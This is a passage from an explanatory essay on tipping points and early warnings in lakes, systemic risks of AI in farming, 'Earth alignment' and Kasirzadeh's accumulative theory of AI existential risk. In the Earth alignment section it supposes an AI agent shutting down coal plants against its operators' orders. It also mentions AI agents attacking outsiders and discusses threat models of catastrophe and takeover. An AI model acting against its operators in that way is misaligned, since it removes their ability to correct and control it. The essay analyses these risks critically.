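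The system is in equilibrium wherever the right-hand side equals zero. With a = 0, that happens at x = 1 (the good state), x = 0, and x = −1 (the collapsed state). The system returns to 1 if x is between 0 and 1, but falls to −1 if x is between −1 and 0. A system in the good state therefore recovers from any sudden downward shock smaller than 1.0.

If *a* worsens slowly enough that the system always has time to settle, the good state moves down a little and the dividing line moves up toward it.

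| Background (a) | Good state | Dividing line | Largest shock it survives | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| −0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 1.68 |
| −0.2 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 1.32 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

At a = −0.3 the system's condition has fallen by about a fifth, but the largest shock it can survive has shrunk by more than half. At a = 0, a shock of 0.5 pushes the system from 1.0 to 0.5, and it recovers. At a = −0.3, the same shock pushes it from 0.79 to 0.29, which is below the dividing line, and it collapses to about −1.13. At a ≈ −0.385 the good state and the dividing line meet and disappear, and beyond that point the system collapses without any shock.

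Restoring the old conditions does not undo the collapse. If a goes back to 0, the collapsed system settles at −1. The collapsed state disappears only when a rises above +0.385, so conditions would have to become much better than they were before the erosion began. A large upward push could also restore the system by carrying it over the dividing line, and the removal of the bream from Lake Veluwe was arguably a push of this kind.

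### Why recovery slows near a threshold

The last column of the table is the basis of a method for predicting collapse. Call the good state x* and suppose that a small disturbance moves the system a distance u away from it. Putting x = x* + u into the equation and dropping the tiny terms in u² and u³ gives

du/dt ≈ −(3x*² − 1) × u

The disturbance shrinks at a rate of 3x*² − 1, which is 2 at a = 0 (where x* is 1), about 0.86 at a = −0.3, and zero at the threshold. The typical recovery time is one divided by this rate, so it rises from 0.5 to about 1.2 and then grows without limit. Ecologists call this *critical slowing down*, and it happens because the forces that push the system back towards the good state weaken as the dividing line approaches.

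Weather and other small disturbances hit a lake all the time, so researchers can detect slow recovery without shocking the lake on purpose. A system that recovers slowly is still partly displaced when the next disturbance arrives, so each measurement resembles the one before it more closely (higher *autocorrelation*) and measurements spread out more widely (higher *variance*). If small random shocks of constant strength hit the model, the correlation between measurements one time unit apart rises from about 0.14 at a = 0 to 0.42 at a = −0.3, and the variance more than doubles. Researchers usually calculate both figures for a window of recent data, slide the window forward in time and check whether the figures are rising.

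Recovery speed can be a misleading proxy for resilience. Multiplying the whole right-hand side of the equation by ten makes the system recover ten times faster, but the good state and the dividing line stay where they were, so the system survives exactly the same sudden shocks. A system that recovers faster than another is therefore not necessarily more resilient, though a slowdown within a single system might be a warning.

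### How well the warnings have worked

The method has worked well in some experiments. A team led by the environmental scientist Michael Pace gradually added nutrients to one lake, left a second alone and enriched a third continuously. When measurements from the first lake crossed limits set in advance, the team stopped adding nutrients. The algae there quickly declined, while the third lake had a large bloom. The University of Virginia reported that the warnings had come more than two weeks before the bloom. *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation* (Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) describes another experiment, in which warning patterns appeared across the surface of an enriched lake before it bloomed, but not in a lake without added nutrients.

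The published results are also encouraging overall. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, collected 229 papers that tested such signals on real data. About 68% reported success, 25% mixed results and only 3% failure. Dakos and colleagues advise caution because most of the studies analysed a collapse already known to have happened, and because researchers are less likely to publish failures.

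O'Brien and colleagues ran a harder test. To account for false alarms, they included 242 records with no critical transition coming alongside 44 that were heading for one. They prepared the data in the way that best helped each method detect real transitions, but most indicators still did no better than chance. The best group of methods, which pooled data from several species, was right 59% of the time on monthly data and 71% on yearly data, and the uncertainty ranges for both figures include 50%.

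A machine-learning model called EWSNet detected 92% of the coming transitions in the monthly data but also gave false alarms in 80% of the records without one. If 10 lakes in 100 were approaching a critical transition, it would give about 9 correct alarms and 72 false ones. A version trained on rescaled data missed 88% of the transitions. O'Brien and colleagues had not tuned the model to each lake, as its developers recommend. Tuning might improve the results, but a manager who knows a lake well enough to do it may not need a generic alarm.

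False alarms can come from more erratic weather, which raises variance even when the system is no closer to a threshold, or from a new sensor, which can change the figures. *Early warning of critical transitions in biodiversity from compositional disorder*, a paper on the make-up of ecological communities, adds that a temporary run of poor seasons can produce the same signals. Dakos and colleagues note that recovery also slows before some smooth, reversible changes, so even a correct signal does not show that a collapse is coming.

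A collapse can also come without these warning signals, because recovery slows before only one of the four kinds of tipping that Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe, the kind in which a gradual change removes the good state. In the model, a system's recovery rate stays at 1.32 as long as a stays at −0.2, but one bad season worth 0.7 would still tip it with no earlier slowdown. Random fluctuations can tip a system this way, and so can a single large shock such as a megafire. A system can also tip because conditions change faster than it can adjust, even though it would have survived the same change made slowly. In some cases recovery even speeds up before a collapse, because the range of survivable conditions narrows while the forces within it get stronger.

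### From lakes to societies

The model fits a society only if the society has a measurable state, a real threshold, and feedback that people do not anticipate and change.

Measurement is a problem even in the drought story. The harvest, the obvious thing to track, rose while the region was becoming more fragile. A better choice of x would be the share of a normal harvest that the region could still bring in during a severe drought, but nobody observes that until a drought comes. Planners could instead count storage tanks, crop varieties and operators able to run the pumps by hand. They would then have to decide how much weight to give each, and the three might not decline together, just as the two groups of plankton in O'Brien's lakes did not.

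Early-warning methods also need long records. According to Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, a window should hold at least 30 to 50 observations, and a common rule of thumb is to make it half the length of the series. With yearly statistics, that means 60 to 100 years of data. Monthly figures would cut this to about five to eight years, but few countries measure anything like institutional competence every month.

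A threshold exists only if feedback is strong enough for decline to cause further decline. In the equation, the term +x provides this feedback. With −x in its place, the system has only one resting point for each value of a, so its condition worsens smoothly as a falls and recovers fully when a is restored. Whether a society resembles the first equation or the second is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one institution to the next.

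Some social systems clearly resemble the first. In a bank run, each withdrawal gives other depositors a reason to withdraw, and a bank that could have met ordinary demands fails within days. The irrigated region might have similar but slower feedback. As operators retire, fewer people can train newcomers, farms have less reason to keep manual valves working, and the job attracts fewer applicants. Rebuilding the skill could then take much longer than losing it did. But this feedback might also be weak. A water authority that noticed the shortage could easily reverse the loss by paying for a training course.

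That possibility is the main reason to doubt that the model carries over. Unlike fish and stoneworts, people can read monitoring reports and change the rules of the system they live in, for example by insuring deposits so that there is less reason to run. Lake Veluwe recovered because people cut the phosphorus and caught the bream. But foresight does not always help, since depositors who expect a bank to fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money. People also need a reason to look for warning signs, and they may see none while harvests are good. Automation could make this worse. *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* warns that AI systems built on historical data are likely to fail when an ecosystem shifts.

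There is little direct evidence from societies. About 12% of the papers that Dakos and colleagues collected were in the social sciences, on subjects such as finance and politics, and none reported a failed signal. Given how the same methods did on lakes, this is more likely to reflect which results get published than to show that societies are unusually predictable. The signal could also be unreliable if AI spreads through a society quickly, because slowing down is a reliable sign only when background conditions change much more slowly than the system recovers. Institutions may need years to adjust to a technology that changes every few months.

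Part of the slow-degradation framing holds even if societies have no thresholds. A region can lose spare capacity, for instance by selling tanks, while its output grows, and anyone who tracks only output will miss the loss. This doesn't require hysteresis. The stronger claim, that the resulting collapse would be hard or impossible to reverse, does depend on feedback like that found in Lake Veluwe. Kasirzadeh applies the pattern of eroded resilience and a final trigger to AI, but leaves the question of where the critical thresholds lie to other work.

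## What sustainability researchers think AI wears down

Sustainability researchers worry that AI might erode the variety of crops and wild species in a landscape, farmers' knowledge of their own land, the independence of one farm from the next, and people's willingness to act together. Later work builds largely on *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability*, the 2021 paper in which Galaz and fourteen co-authors sorted these worries into four risks. They set aside AI's own energy use and examined what could happen as AI spread through farming, forestry and fishing.

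### What the 2021 paper counted

The authors searched Crunchbase, a database of technology companies and their investors, to see where the technology was spreading. They found 1,114 companies developing sensors, robots or AI-supported analysis for farming, forestry and aquaculture. Farming was the most prominent sector, and China and the United States stood out for investment. The count reflects where companies expected to make money. It doesn't measure how many farms used the products, and it includes companies whose products may have used little AI, such as makers of connected soil sensors.

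The authors also collected 186 public documents on principles for responsible AI and counted how often certain keywords appeared. Social concerns received far more emphasis than environmental ones. The authors call this metric rough and imperfect, and a document can mention the environment often without committing anyone to act. *Position* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026), which calls for "planet-centered" AI, cites analyses from 2019 to 2025 in which only 16–26% of AI ethics guidelines explicitly addressed the environment or non-human life. The neglect is well documented, but it doesn't show that the environmental risks are large.

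The four risks have less evidence behind them. The authors drew them from research in several fields, without a systematic review, and mostly describe what could happen. Some steps in their reasoning are *observed*, meaning someone has recorded them. Others are *expert judgement*, meaning people who know the field believe them, or *conjecture*, meaning the mechanism is plausible but has no documented case. The steps are easiest to follow in one place, such as the irrigated region in the drought story.

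### Advice from the wrong farm

The company behind the region's software might have developed it on large, level, single-crop farms with sensors in every field and long records. The region's smallholders work steep plots, grow sorghum and beans together and write little down. The software would treat their plots as small versions of those farms. It would recommend a planting date and a dose of fertiliser suited to deep, flat soil, and the harvest would suffer.

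A model that works in one setting can give bad results in another, which Galaz and colleagues call *transfer context bias*. The data can also be too thin for the place where a model is meant to work, which they call *training data bias*. The poorest people tend to appear least in digital data, so the errors fall on the farmers whom a bad harvest would hurt most. A bank that bases loans on the software's yield forecasts may also refuse these smallholders credit. Farmers can also misuse good advice. According to *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability*, many use precision tools to apply more nitrogen fertiliser, hoping for higher yields, when the tools should help them apply less.

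That misuse of fertiliser has been observed, but the transfer from large farms to small ones is still conjecture. Four years later, *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025) used the same example and still described it as a possibility.

The closest direct observation comes from waste sorting. For *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) interviewed two specialists in waste-sorting robots. One had seen a model trained at one plant fail at another plant nearby. The other's company had given up on building a single model for all kinds of waste. If nearby plants differ that much, fields on different continents probably do too. However, two interviews cannot show how common such failures are.

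The sorting companies noticed the problem and changed their approach. A smallholder would find that harder, because a sorting robot handles a stream of items whose correct labels people can check, whereas a farm has one or two harvests a year, and a poor harvest might be due to the weather.

### Who can spread the cost

Suppose the company fixes the advice. The sensors and subscription cost a farm $10,000 a year whatever its size and raise its income by $20 an acre, so a farm needs 500 acres to break even. A farm of 2,000 acres gains $30,000 a year after paying for the system. A farm of 100 acres would lose $8,000, so it doesn't buy the system. If the large farms then harvest more and the price of the crop falls, the small farm earns less than before, although it has changed nothing and nobody has treated it badly.

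Surveys in the United States show a gap in adoption between large and small farms. *Precision agriculture use increases with farm size and varies widely by technology* (USDA Economic Research Service, 2024) reports that 70% of large crop farms and 52% of midsize farms used automatic steering on tractors and other equipment in 2023. The figure for small farms was 9%, according to Agriculture Dive, a trade publication. In *Trends and Drivers of Precision Agriculture Adoption*, Wongpiyabovorn, Wang and Oyebanji (2026) used the 2022 farm census to put national adoption of precision agriculture at 12.2%, and found that farm size and internet access both made a significant difference.

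These figures do not show that small farms lost income. Some of the small farms with the lowest adoption belong to retired farmers, who have little reason to invest. Automatic steering is also a much older and simpler technology than the AI models that worry Galaz and colleagues.

The result depends largely on how a company charges. At $2 an acre with no fixed fee, the same system would benefit farms of every size. Outcomes might still be unequal, because a supplier with detailed data on each farm could charge each farmer as much as that farmer can pay. IPES-Food, a think tank on sustainable food systems, expects farmers to become more dependent on suppliers. *Big Tech leave poor farmers sidelined in AI revolution*, a news article about the group's 2026 report, quotes co-chair Lim Li Ching warning of "technological lock-ins" once farmers enter a company's closed system. This is expert judgement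 from a group that campaigns for farmer-led alternatives.

### What efficiency costs

The 2021 paper comes closest to the ecology of lakes and forests when it discusses the trade-off between efficiency and resilience. Galaz and colleagues accept efficiency in power grids and traffic, but are concerned that managing a living system for the largest output of a few goods often undermines the rest of it. Species that nobody harvests still pollinate crops, eat pests and break down dead matter, and a varied landscape is more likely to contain something that survives a drought or a new disease.

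A small calculation shows how software could reduce resilience without making any mistake. The region can plant two varieties, and one year in ten brings a drought. The numbers are invented, in tonnes per hectare:

| Planting | Normal year | Drought year | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety A only | 10 | 2 | 9.2 |
| Variety B only | 7 | 6 | 6.9 |
| Half of each | 8.5 | 4 | 8.05 |

Software that maximises the average harvest recommends variety A everywhere, even if it has perfect information about droughts. Planting half the land with each variety would lower the average harvest by 1.15 tonnes a year but double the harvest in a drought. If planners required the software to guarantee at least 4 tonnes every year, it would recommend the even split. The weakness comes from the goal, so people can correct it if somebody is willing to accept the lower average.

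Galaz and colleagues expect the pattern to spread from seeds to whole landscapes. If automation pays best on large farms, owners have a reason to merge fields and grow fewer crops. Pérez-Ortiz gives the example of drones that reduce pesticide use. The drones succeed on any measure taken in the field, but most smallholders cannot get them, so land shifts towards large single-crop farms, which depend on heavy pesticide use.

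Knowledge can disappear along with the small plots. A family that has farmed a hillside for generations may know which corner stays damp in a dry year. If no sensor has recorded this, the region loses that knowledge when the family moves to town. Such knowledge has helped some communities and ecosystems withstand change, and data-driven methods do not easily capture it. A food and water security expert whom Schön and colleagues interviewed feared that farmers would unlearn traditional techniques and lose their knowledge of wild plants. The expert was describing a future risk and did not cite any measured loss.

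Industrial farming has produced high yields of a few crops while biodiversity declined. This is well established, but it began long before AI. A good deal of ecological research supports the judgement that lower diversity weakens resilience. The claim that AI is speeding up the process is conjecture, and *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* concedes that it will be hard to test because so many other things change how people use land.

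According to adoption figures, large farms buy more of the technology, and they often had simpler landscapes to begin with. Comparing farms that use AI with farms that do not would therefore link AI to simplified landscapes even if AI had no effect. Researchers would need to follow similar farms over many years, some that adopt AI and some that do not, and record their crops, hedges and wildlife starting before adoption.

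Autonomous machines could also make farm landscapes more varied. Large tractors are economical partly because one driver can cover so much ground, and that advantage disappears when a machine needs no driver. Al-Amin, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues (2023), in *Economics of field size and shape for autonomous crop machines*, start from the hypothesis that such machines would make small, irregular fields profitable. A German scenario analysis, the Thünen Institute's *New crop production systems with autonomous agricultural machinery*, concludes that small robots could let farmers grow different plants close together. These are also conjectures. The electronics cost about as much for a small machine as for a large one, which still favours large machines in large fields. Whether landscapes become simpler may depend more on which machines manufacturers build than on AI.

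### One failure for every farm

*Cascading dependence* means that many systems rely on the same technology or on each other, so that one failure spreads. If 100 farms make planting decisions independently, each with a 5% chance of a ruinous mistake each year, about five fail in a typical year and the other 95 can lend them seed and grain. If all 100 follow one model with the same 5% chance of being badly wrong, the average is still five failures a year. But on average, no farms fail in nineteen years out of twenty, and in the other year they all fail and nobody has grain to lend.

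A shared model might well be better than the farmers' own judgement. If it fails in only 1% of years, average losses fall by four-fifths, and the company can repair a fault on every farm at once. The region would have fewer failures, but its worst case would be more severe. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the region can fall back on, such as stored grain or trade with places that use different software.

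Failures can also spread between linked systems that do different jobs. In the region, a faulty yield forecast might lead the water authority to release water too early, leaving too little for farms that never used the forecast. Galaz and colleagues borrow the term *normal accidents* for breakdowns that arise inside a complicated system without any attack. Schön and colleagues add that one model's output increasingly serves as another's input, so an error can pass through several systems before anyone notices it. They also note that many products rely on the same few underlying models, which would give apparently unrelated sectors a common weakness.

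Attackers can exploit the same links. In June 2021 ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, forced many meat plants in the United States to shut down. This case supports the worry about food producers' reliance on digital systems more than any claim about AI. The idea that one faulty AI model could cause a farming disaster across a whole region remains conjecture.

Connection can also be a strength. Galaz and colleagues mention Bali's traditional farming systems, where decentralised problem-solving has proved complex and resilient. They suggest that AI might extend such arrangements. The imagined region is fragile because all its farms take their decisions from one source.

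### Whether an unjust system is a fragile one

The 2021 paper lists unequal access to AI alongside cascading failure as a systemic risk. In *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence*, Gaffney, Luers and colleagues (2025) argue that protecting the environment requires people to act together, and that widening inequality reduces trust in the institutions that organise this. Societies with less trust find it harder to agree on public goods. In the region, smallholders who have lost land to neighbours with better software might ignore a rationing order from a water authority that they think serves those neighbours, and keep pumping until the reservoir empties and everyone's crops die.

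Gaffney and colleagues cite earlier research for the links between inequality, trust and cooperation, but the claim that AI will widen inequality enough to damage cooperation is a forecast. Comparisons between societies also cannot easily show whether inequality causes distrust, because distrust may produce inequality by weakening support for taxes and public services.

A system can also be both unjust and stable. Suppose ten landowners end up with the whole region. They can quickly agree on water rationing, which a thousand smallholders might never manage. When a drought comes, the owners dismiss their seasonal workers and the estates survive. The system is resilient by the ecologists' definition, though it survives by passing the losses on to the workers. This outcome is closer to lock-in than to collapse. Objections to it would have to rest on justice, because the prediction that inequality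 will bring the system down would be wrong.

Inequality can also increase fragility more directly, in a way that does not depend on trust. If the smallholders who sell their land are the ones growing several crops, each sale reduces the variety of crops in the region. Galaz and colleagues cite evidence that smaller farms tend to be the most productive and biodiverse over long periods. Researchers could test whether sales have this effect by counting crop varieties before and after land changes hands. If the new owners planted as many varieties as the old ones, the region would be more unequal but no more fragile in this respect.

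### The expert assessment of December 2025

Schön and colleagues published their work in December 2025 as an "expert assessment", part of a German government-funded research project on systemic and existential risks. They reviewed academic and other literature without a systematic protocol, and did not have a panel of experts rate the risks. They then held six interviews, two for each of three case studies: agriculture and biodiversity, oil and gas, and waste management. They describe the interviews as illustrations that cannot show how common a problem is.

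Their main contribution is a framework with three levels. *Structural conditions*, such as concentrated economic power, weak regulation, pressure for quick profits and secrecy about how systems work, make harm more likely. *Amplification mechanisms* spread the harm, and *manifested impacts* are the observable results. For example, the food expert said that money and data for training models were likely to go to countries and farmers that were already fairly wealthy (a structural condition). Models might then overlook the less common crops of small farms (an amplification mechanism), and those crops and the knowledge of how to grow them could decline (an impact).

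The framework also includes loops in which an impact strengthens its own cause. In one, officials adopt AI as the objective way to manage soil or fish stocks, and local expertise fades from disuse. Managers then depend on the AI, and their dependence seems to confirm that they needed it all along. A threshold requires feedback of this kind, but Schön and colleagues do not measure how strong it is. They acknowledge that large-scale disruption of ecosystems by AI has not been quantified.

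They consider the *rebound effect* one of the best-supported mechanisms. When a process becomes more efficient, it also becomes cheaper, so people do more of it. The extreme case is the *Jevons paradox*, in which people do so much more that total use of the resource rises. The economist William Jevons described it in 1865, after more efficient steam engines had increased the demand for coal. Suppose the region's software reduces the water needed per hectare by 20%. If farmers respond by irrigating 30% more land, total use rises by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). The region still saves water if the irrigated area grows by less than 25%.

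Whether self-driving cars reduce operating emissions depends on how much more people drive. Pérez-Ortiz cites an average 21% cut in these emissions from better fuel economy, and estimates that households would drive between 2% and 47% more. An increase of about 27%, well within that range, would cancel the saving. For farming, the evidence in the assessment is a conjecture from one interviewee who knows the field that AI could "supercharge" the paradox.

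### What the same researchers hope for

Most of these researchers want more AI in environmental work. Gaffney and colleagues expect it to improve weather and disease prediction, fertiliser use, and the forecasts that help electricity grids use less fossil fuel. Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues reviewed more than 8,500 publications and call responsible uses of AI in sustainability research an urgent necessity. One of their examples is a US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration system that forecasts harmful algal blooms in places such as Lake Erie, so that health officials and fisheries can prepare. Google DeepMind funded much of the work behind the review and employs two of its authors.

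AI might also help with the weaknesses that the 2021 paper describes. *AgroAskAI* (2025) presents an advisory system for smallholders and warns that uniform advice can leave farmers less well adapted to their conditions. *AI-integrated models for assessing agricultural resilience* (2026) proposes using AI agents to combine existing models of crops, supply chains and the wider economy. It defines agricultural resilience as the ability to withstand and adjust to shocks without lasting losses in output, income or ecological function. A tool that estimated resilience in advance could show planners where it is declining even as harvests rise. But the tool would need data from the relevant farms, and such data are scarce. In the literature that Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues reviewed, the United States had 2,548 mentions or author affiliations, the Maldives had two and Tuvalu had none.

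Galaz (2025) gives a much darker account in *Dark Machines*, a book on AI, digitalisation and automation, warning that these technologies may speed up discrimination, automate inequality, spread misinformation and reduce the resilience of people and the planet. Galaz told the Beijer Institute (2025), a Swedish research institute for ecological economics, that earlier discussions of AI and sustainability lacked "a proper systems view" and neglected power and politics.

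The book and the review conflict less than they appear to, because the review is about scientists using AI as a research method, while the book is about companies and governments building it into an economy that already damages ecosystems. Better forecasts of algal blooms don't stop a food company from using AI to sell more of the products that pollute the lake.

### Earth alignment

Gaffney and colleagues, with Galaz among them, proposed *Earth alignment* as a guide for telling good uses from bad. It means steering the development, deployment and use of AI towards a stable planet and its care, for the benefit of humankind. AI systems fall on a spectrum from strong alignment to strong misalignment. To count as strongly aligned, a system has to meet three criteria throughout its life:

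- It helps production and consumption become sustainable, or at least does not obstruct this.
- People have fair access to AI tools for sustainability, and power does not become concentrated.
- It supports social cohesion, trust and access to reliable information.

AI safety researchers use "alignment" to mean that a system does what its developers and users intend, whatever those intentions are. Earth alignment also sets standards for the intentions themselves. Software that finds new oil for a company does what its users want, so it is aligned in the safety researchers' sense, but it would fail the first criterion of Earth alignment. An agent that shut down coal plants against its operators' orders might reduce emissions, but safety researchers would consider it a dangerous failure. Gaffney and colleagues say their principle also covers the technical side of alignment, but none of its three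 criteria requires that people be able to correct a system or switch it off.

The criteria can also conflict. Cheap irrigation software for every smallholder would meet the criterion of fair access, but if it led farmers to irrigate far more land, it could drain the rivers. Gaffney and colleagues give no rule for weighing one criterion against another. They propose that governments consider classifying an AI system as high or unacceptable risk if it could foreseeably threaten the stability of the Earth system. They also propose that companies report on the effects of their business models as well as their emissions. A regulator applying the first proposal to farming software would have to show that the software was making landscapes simpler, which, according to the 2021 paper, would probably be hard to establish.

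## Many small harms adding up to an existential catastrophe

Sustainability researchers describe many ways AI might weaken a society, but seldom ask whether the damage could permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh argues that it could, and that the cause might be harms usually treated as ethical problems. Many researchers treat AI ethics and existential risk as separate subjects. In 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his worries differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not regard as "existentially serious".

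Kasirzadeh's *accumulative hypothesis* is that existential risk from AI comes from a build-up of "smaller, lower-severity disruptions", which together weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She contrasts it with the *decisive hypothesis*, her name for the conventional view. On that view the risk lies in abrupt, large-scale events, caused by an AI far more capable than people, that kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The hypotheses differ on three points:

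| | Decisive hypothesis | Accumulative hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the disturbance | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems, each causing local trouble |
| How it spreads | Quickly and everywhere, because the system can reach every important sector | Along particular links between sectors, and more slowly |
| How catastrophe develops | In one direction, as each gain in power makes the next one easier | Through disruptions that reinforce one another, with partial recoveries, while society gets worse at correcting itself |

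### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. The scenario is set in 2040, when AI assistants run much of daily life and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data.

The first harm in the scenario is *manipulation*. Faked videos and personalised propaganda pollute public debate until rational discussion is nearly impossible, and each successful deception makes its victim easier to deceive again. AI can persuade people, and *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites a controlled study in which a personalised version of the language model GPT-4 was highly persuasive compared with human debaters. But the scenario includes no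 evidence that this ability to win debates could grow into the far larger effect of destroying a society's ability to hold them.

*Insecurity* covers criminals taking over household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories with little expertise designing deadly pathogens, and people no longer being able to tell real messages from fake ones. The AISI incident of July 2026 has made AI agents attacking outsiders a much less speculative danger than it was when Kasirzadeh wrote. On pathogens, she cites a 2022 experiment in which a drug company used computers to design compounds resembling the nerve agent VX. That is evidence about designing poisons, but starting an epidemic would also require making a living organism and spreading it.

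Surveillance is the best-documented link. Kasirzadeh points to cases in two democracies, phone hacking aimed at opposition politicians in Greece and Poland's use of spyware against civil society groups. Neither case shows that AI was necessary, though. She also says research has directly tied self-censorship to AI surveillance in several societies. The study she cites is qualitative research in Uganda and Zimbabwe, which can document self-censorship but can't measure how much of it is due to AI.

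Kasirzadeh mostly stipulates the *economic destabilisation* in her scenario. By 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. A universal basic income fails because companies resist the taxes to pay for it, while American-led and Chinese-led blocs run separate economies. Kasirzadeh does not derive these figures from a model. She also assumes that AI takes over most of the new work it creates, which is one of the main points economists dispute.

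*Rights infringement* largely repeats the effects of surveillance, since people who know they are being watched stop expressing dissent. Discriminatory profiling is a separate harm, but the five headings still cover fewer than five independent problems.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents at once. Kasirzadeh does not say who launches it or why. Markets crash, people riot, and years of fakes have eroded the trust needed for an effective emergency response. AI systems make more mistakes in the unfamiliar conditions, which disrupts hospitals and communications. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

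Failures can cascade through power grids, as they did in North America and Europe in 2003. Each later step, from blackout to riots to world war, is imaginable, but the sequence has no comparable precedent. The scenario ends with recovery "extremely challenging" and irreversible collapse a real possibility, so it leaves out the step that would make the catastrophe existential.

Doubts about one link do not refute the hypothesis, because other harms or another trigger could take its place. The hypothesis depends more on the harms interacting. If manipulation, unemployment and surveillance each did their damage separately, they would be serious problems that governments could tackle one at a time. Kasirzadeh proposes computer simulations of how such harms compound, but has not run any.

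### Why the slow story needs a sudden event

Without the cyberattack, the world of 2040 is miserable and fragile, but it survives. The accumulative hypothesis therefore combines the two framings. Erosion determines how large a shock society can survive, and the shock itself is an abrupt event.

The risk of collapse depends on how often serious shocks come, multiplied by the share of them that are fatal. To take invented numbers, suppose a serious shock comes once every five years on average. In a resilient society one shock in 200 is fatal, which gives a 2% chance of collapse over twenty years. If erosion raises the fatal share to one in ten, that chance rises to about 33%. Halving either the number of shocks or the fatal share would then cut it to about 18%, so work on preventing cyberattacks and work on public trust would reduce the same risk.

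Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives a small precedent, the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Automated trading had spread through American stock markets over several years when one very large sell order set off a wave of selling by high-speed algorithms. The market lost almost $1 trillion in value, then rebounded within half an hour. The crash is good evidence that slow entrenchment can end abruptly, but not that the resulting collapse would last.

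Some slow routes to existential catastrophe need no trigger. Kulveit and colleagues list Kasirzadeh's hypothesis and Bostrom's "whimpers", which involve no final shock, as forerunners of their own work. They also mention Bostrom's later image of a "Disneyland with no children", in which civilisation keeps growing after consciousness has disappeared from it.

### Two objections and Kasirzadeh's replies

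A critic could say that the events of 2040 would be terrible but not existential, because humanity has survived the collapse of civilisations before. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now far more closely connected than it has ever been. COVID-19, for example, started in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere.

This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent, and the pandemic is an awkward example because economies recovered from it. A global collapse would leave no unharmed neighbours to send help, which is a reason to expect a slow recovery. For the collapse to be permanent, something would have to prevent society from recovering, as mud and bream kept Lake Veluwe murky, and Kasirzadeh does not identify anything that would. She also allows for a weaker reading of the hypothesis, in which the outcome is catastrophic but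 not existential, and her reply supports that reading much better.

The other objection is that nobody could track so many small, interacting effects, which would make the hypothesis useless for assessing risk. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage because it reflects how AI affects real societies better than the paperclip-maximizer scenario does. She wants monitoring systems that detect compounding harm before it reaches a threshold.

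A realistic model can still be unusable. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers do not yet know which early-warning signals to look for or how different feedback loops interact. In lakes, most indicators did no better than chance, which is discouraging. Her case is stronger if she means only that a danger can be large and hard to measure. She concludes only that there is "no inherent reason" to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, which is not evidence that it is likely.

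### If AI stops improving

In the technical plateau, one of the four survival stories described earlier, humanity survives because AI never becomes extremely powerful. Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to challenge this story in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025). She argues that even systems of limited ability could make banks, armies and governments fragile if they spread through them without adequate safeguards. A plateau would rule out a takeover by superintelligence but not this danger.

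Leaving erosion out of the model matters most for optimists' estimates. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a plateau still leaves a 2% chance of existential collapse through erosion. For someone who gives each of the four layers of protection a 50% chance of working, including erosion raises the estimated risk from about 6% to about 7%. For someone who gives each layer a 90% chance, it raises the estimate from 0.01% to about 1.8%.

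In December 2025 Cappelen and colleagues replied that their model covers thousands of years and so can include slow disasters. If fairly weak systems drove humanity extinct over several centuries, the group would say that no technical plateau had occurred, because the systems had proved powerful enough to cause extinction. This keeps the model consistent but makes a plateau much harder to establish. Showing that people were safe would require proof both that AI research had hit a scientific barrier and that the systems already in use could do no lasting damage.

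Vredenburgh also doubts that accidents will provide enough warning. Cappelen and colleagues had hoped that accidents might win support for a ban on dangerous AI. Vredenburgh's counterexample is banking, where decades of deregulation let banks hold less and less cash. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so isolated failures did not lead to stricter rules, and the system looked robust until it was close to its tipping point. Central banks now run stress tests, which simulate a shock to see whether a bank could withstand it. Nobody has yet developed an equivalent for a society's dependence on AI.

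Judging each system separately has a similar weakness. A regulator might reject anything that carries more than a 1% risk of catastrophe. If a thousand AI systems each add a 0.01% risk, the regulator would approve every one, and the combined risk would be about 9.5%. Had the regulator considered all thousand together, it would have rejected them. Under the *precautionary principle*, decision-makers should avoid policies that are sufficiently likely to cause very serious harm, but the principle doesn't specify whether to assess risks separately or together. Cappelen and colleagues respond that an ideal regulator would also consider how each year of deployment makes AI harder to remove later, and would eventually halt deployment. They concede that this is unlikely in real politics.

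### People who fight back

The argument so far assumes that people let the damage accumulate. Jedlička (2026) challenges this assumption in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues contain only reinforcing feedback, in which harm leads to more harm, and leave out balancing feedback, in which harm provokes a response that reduces it.

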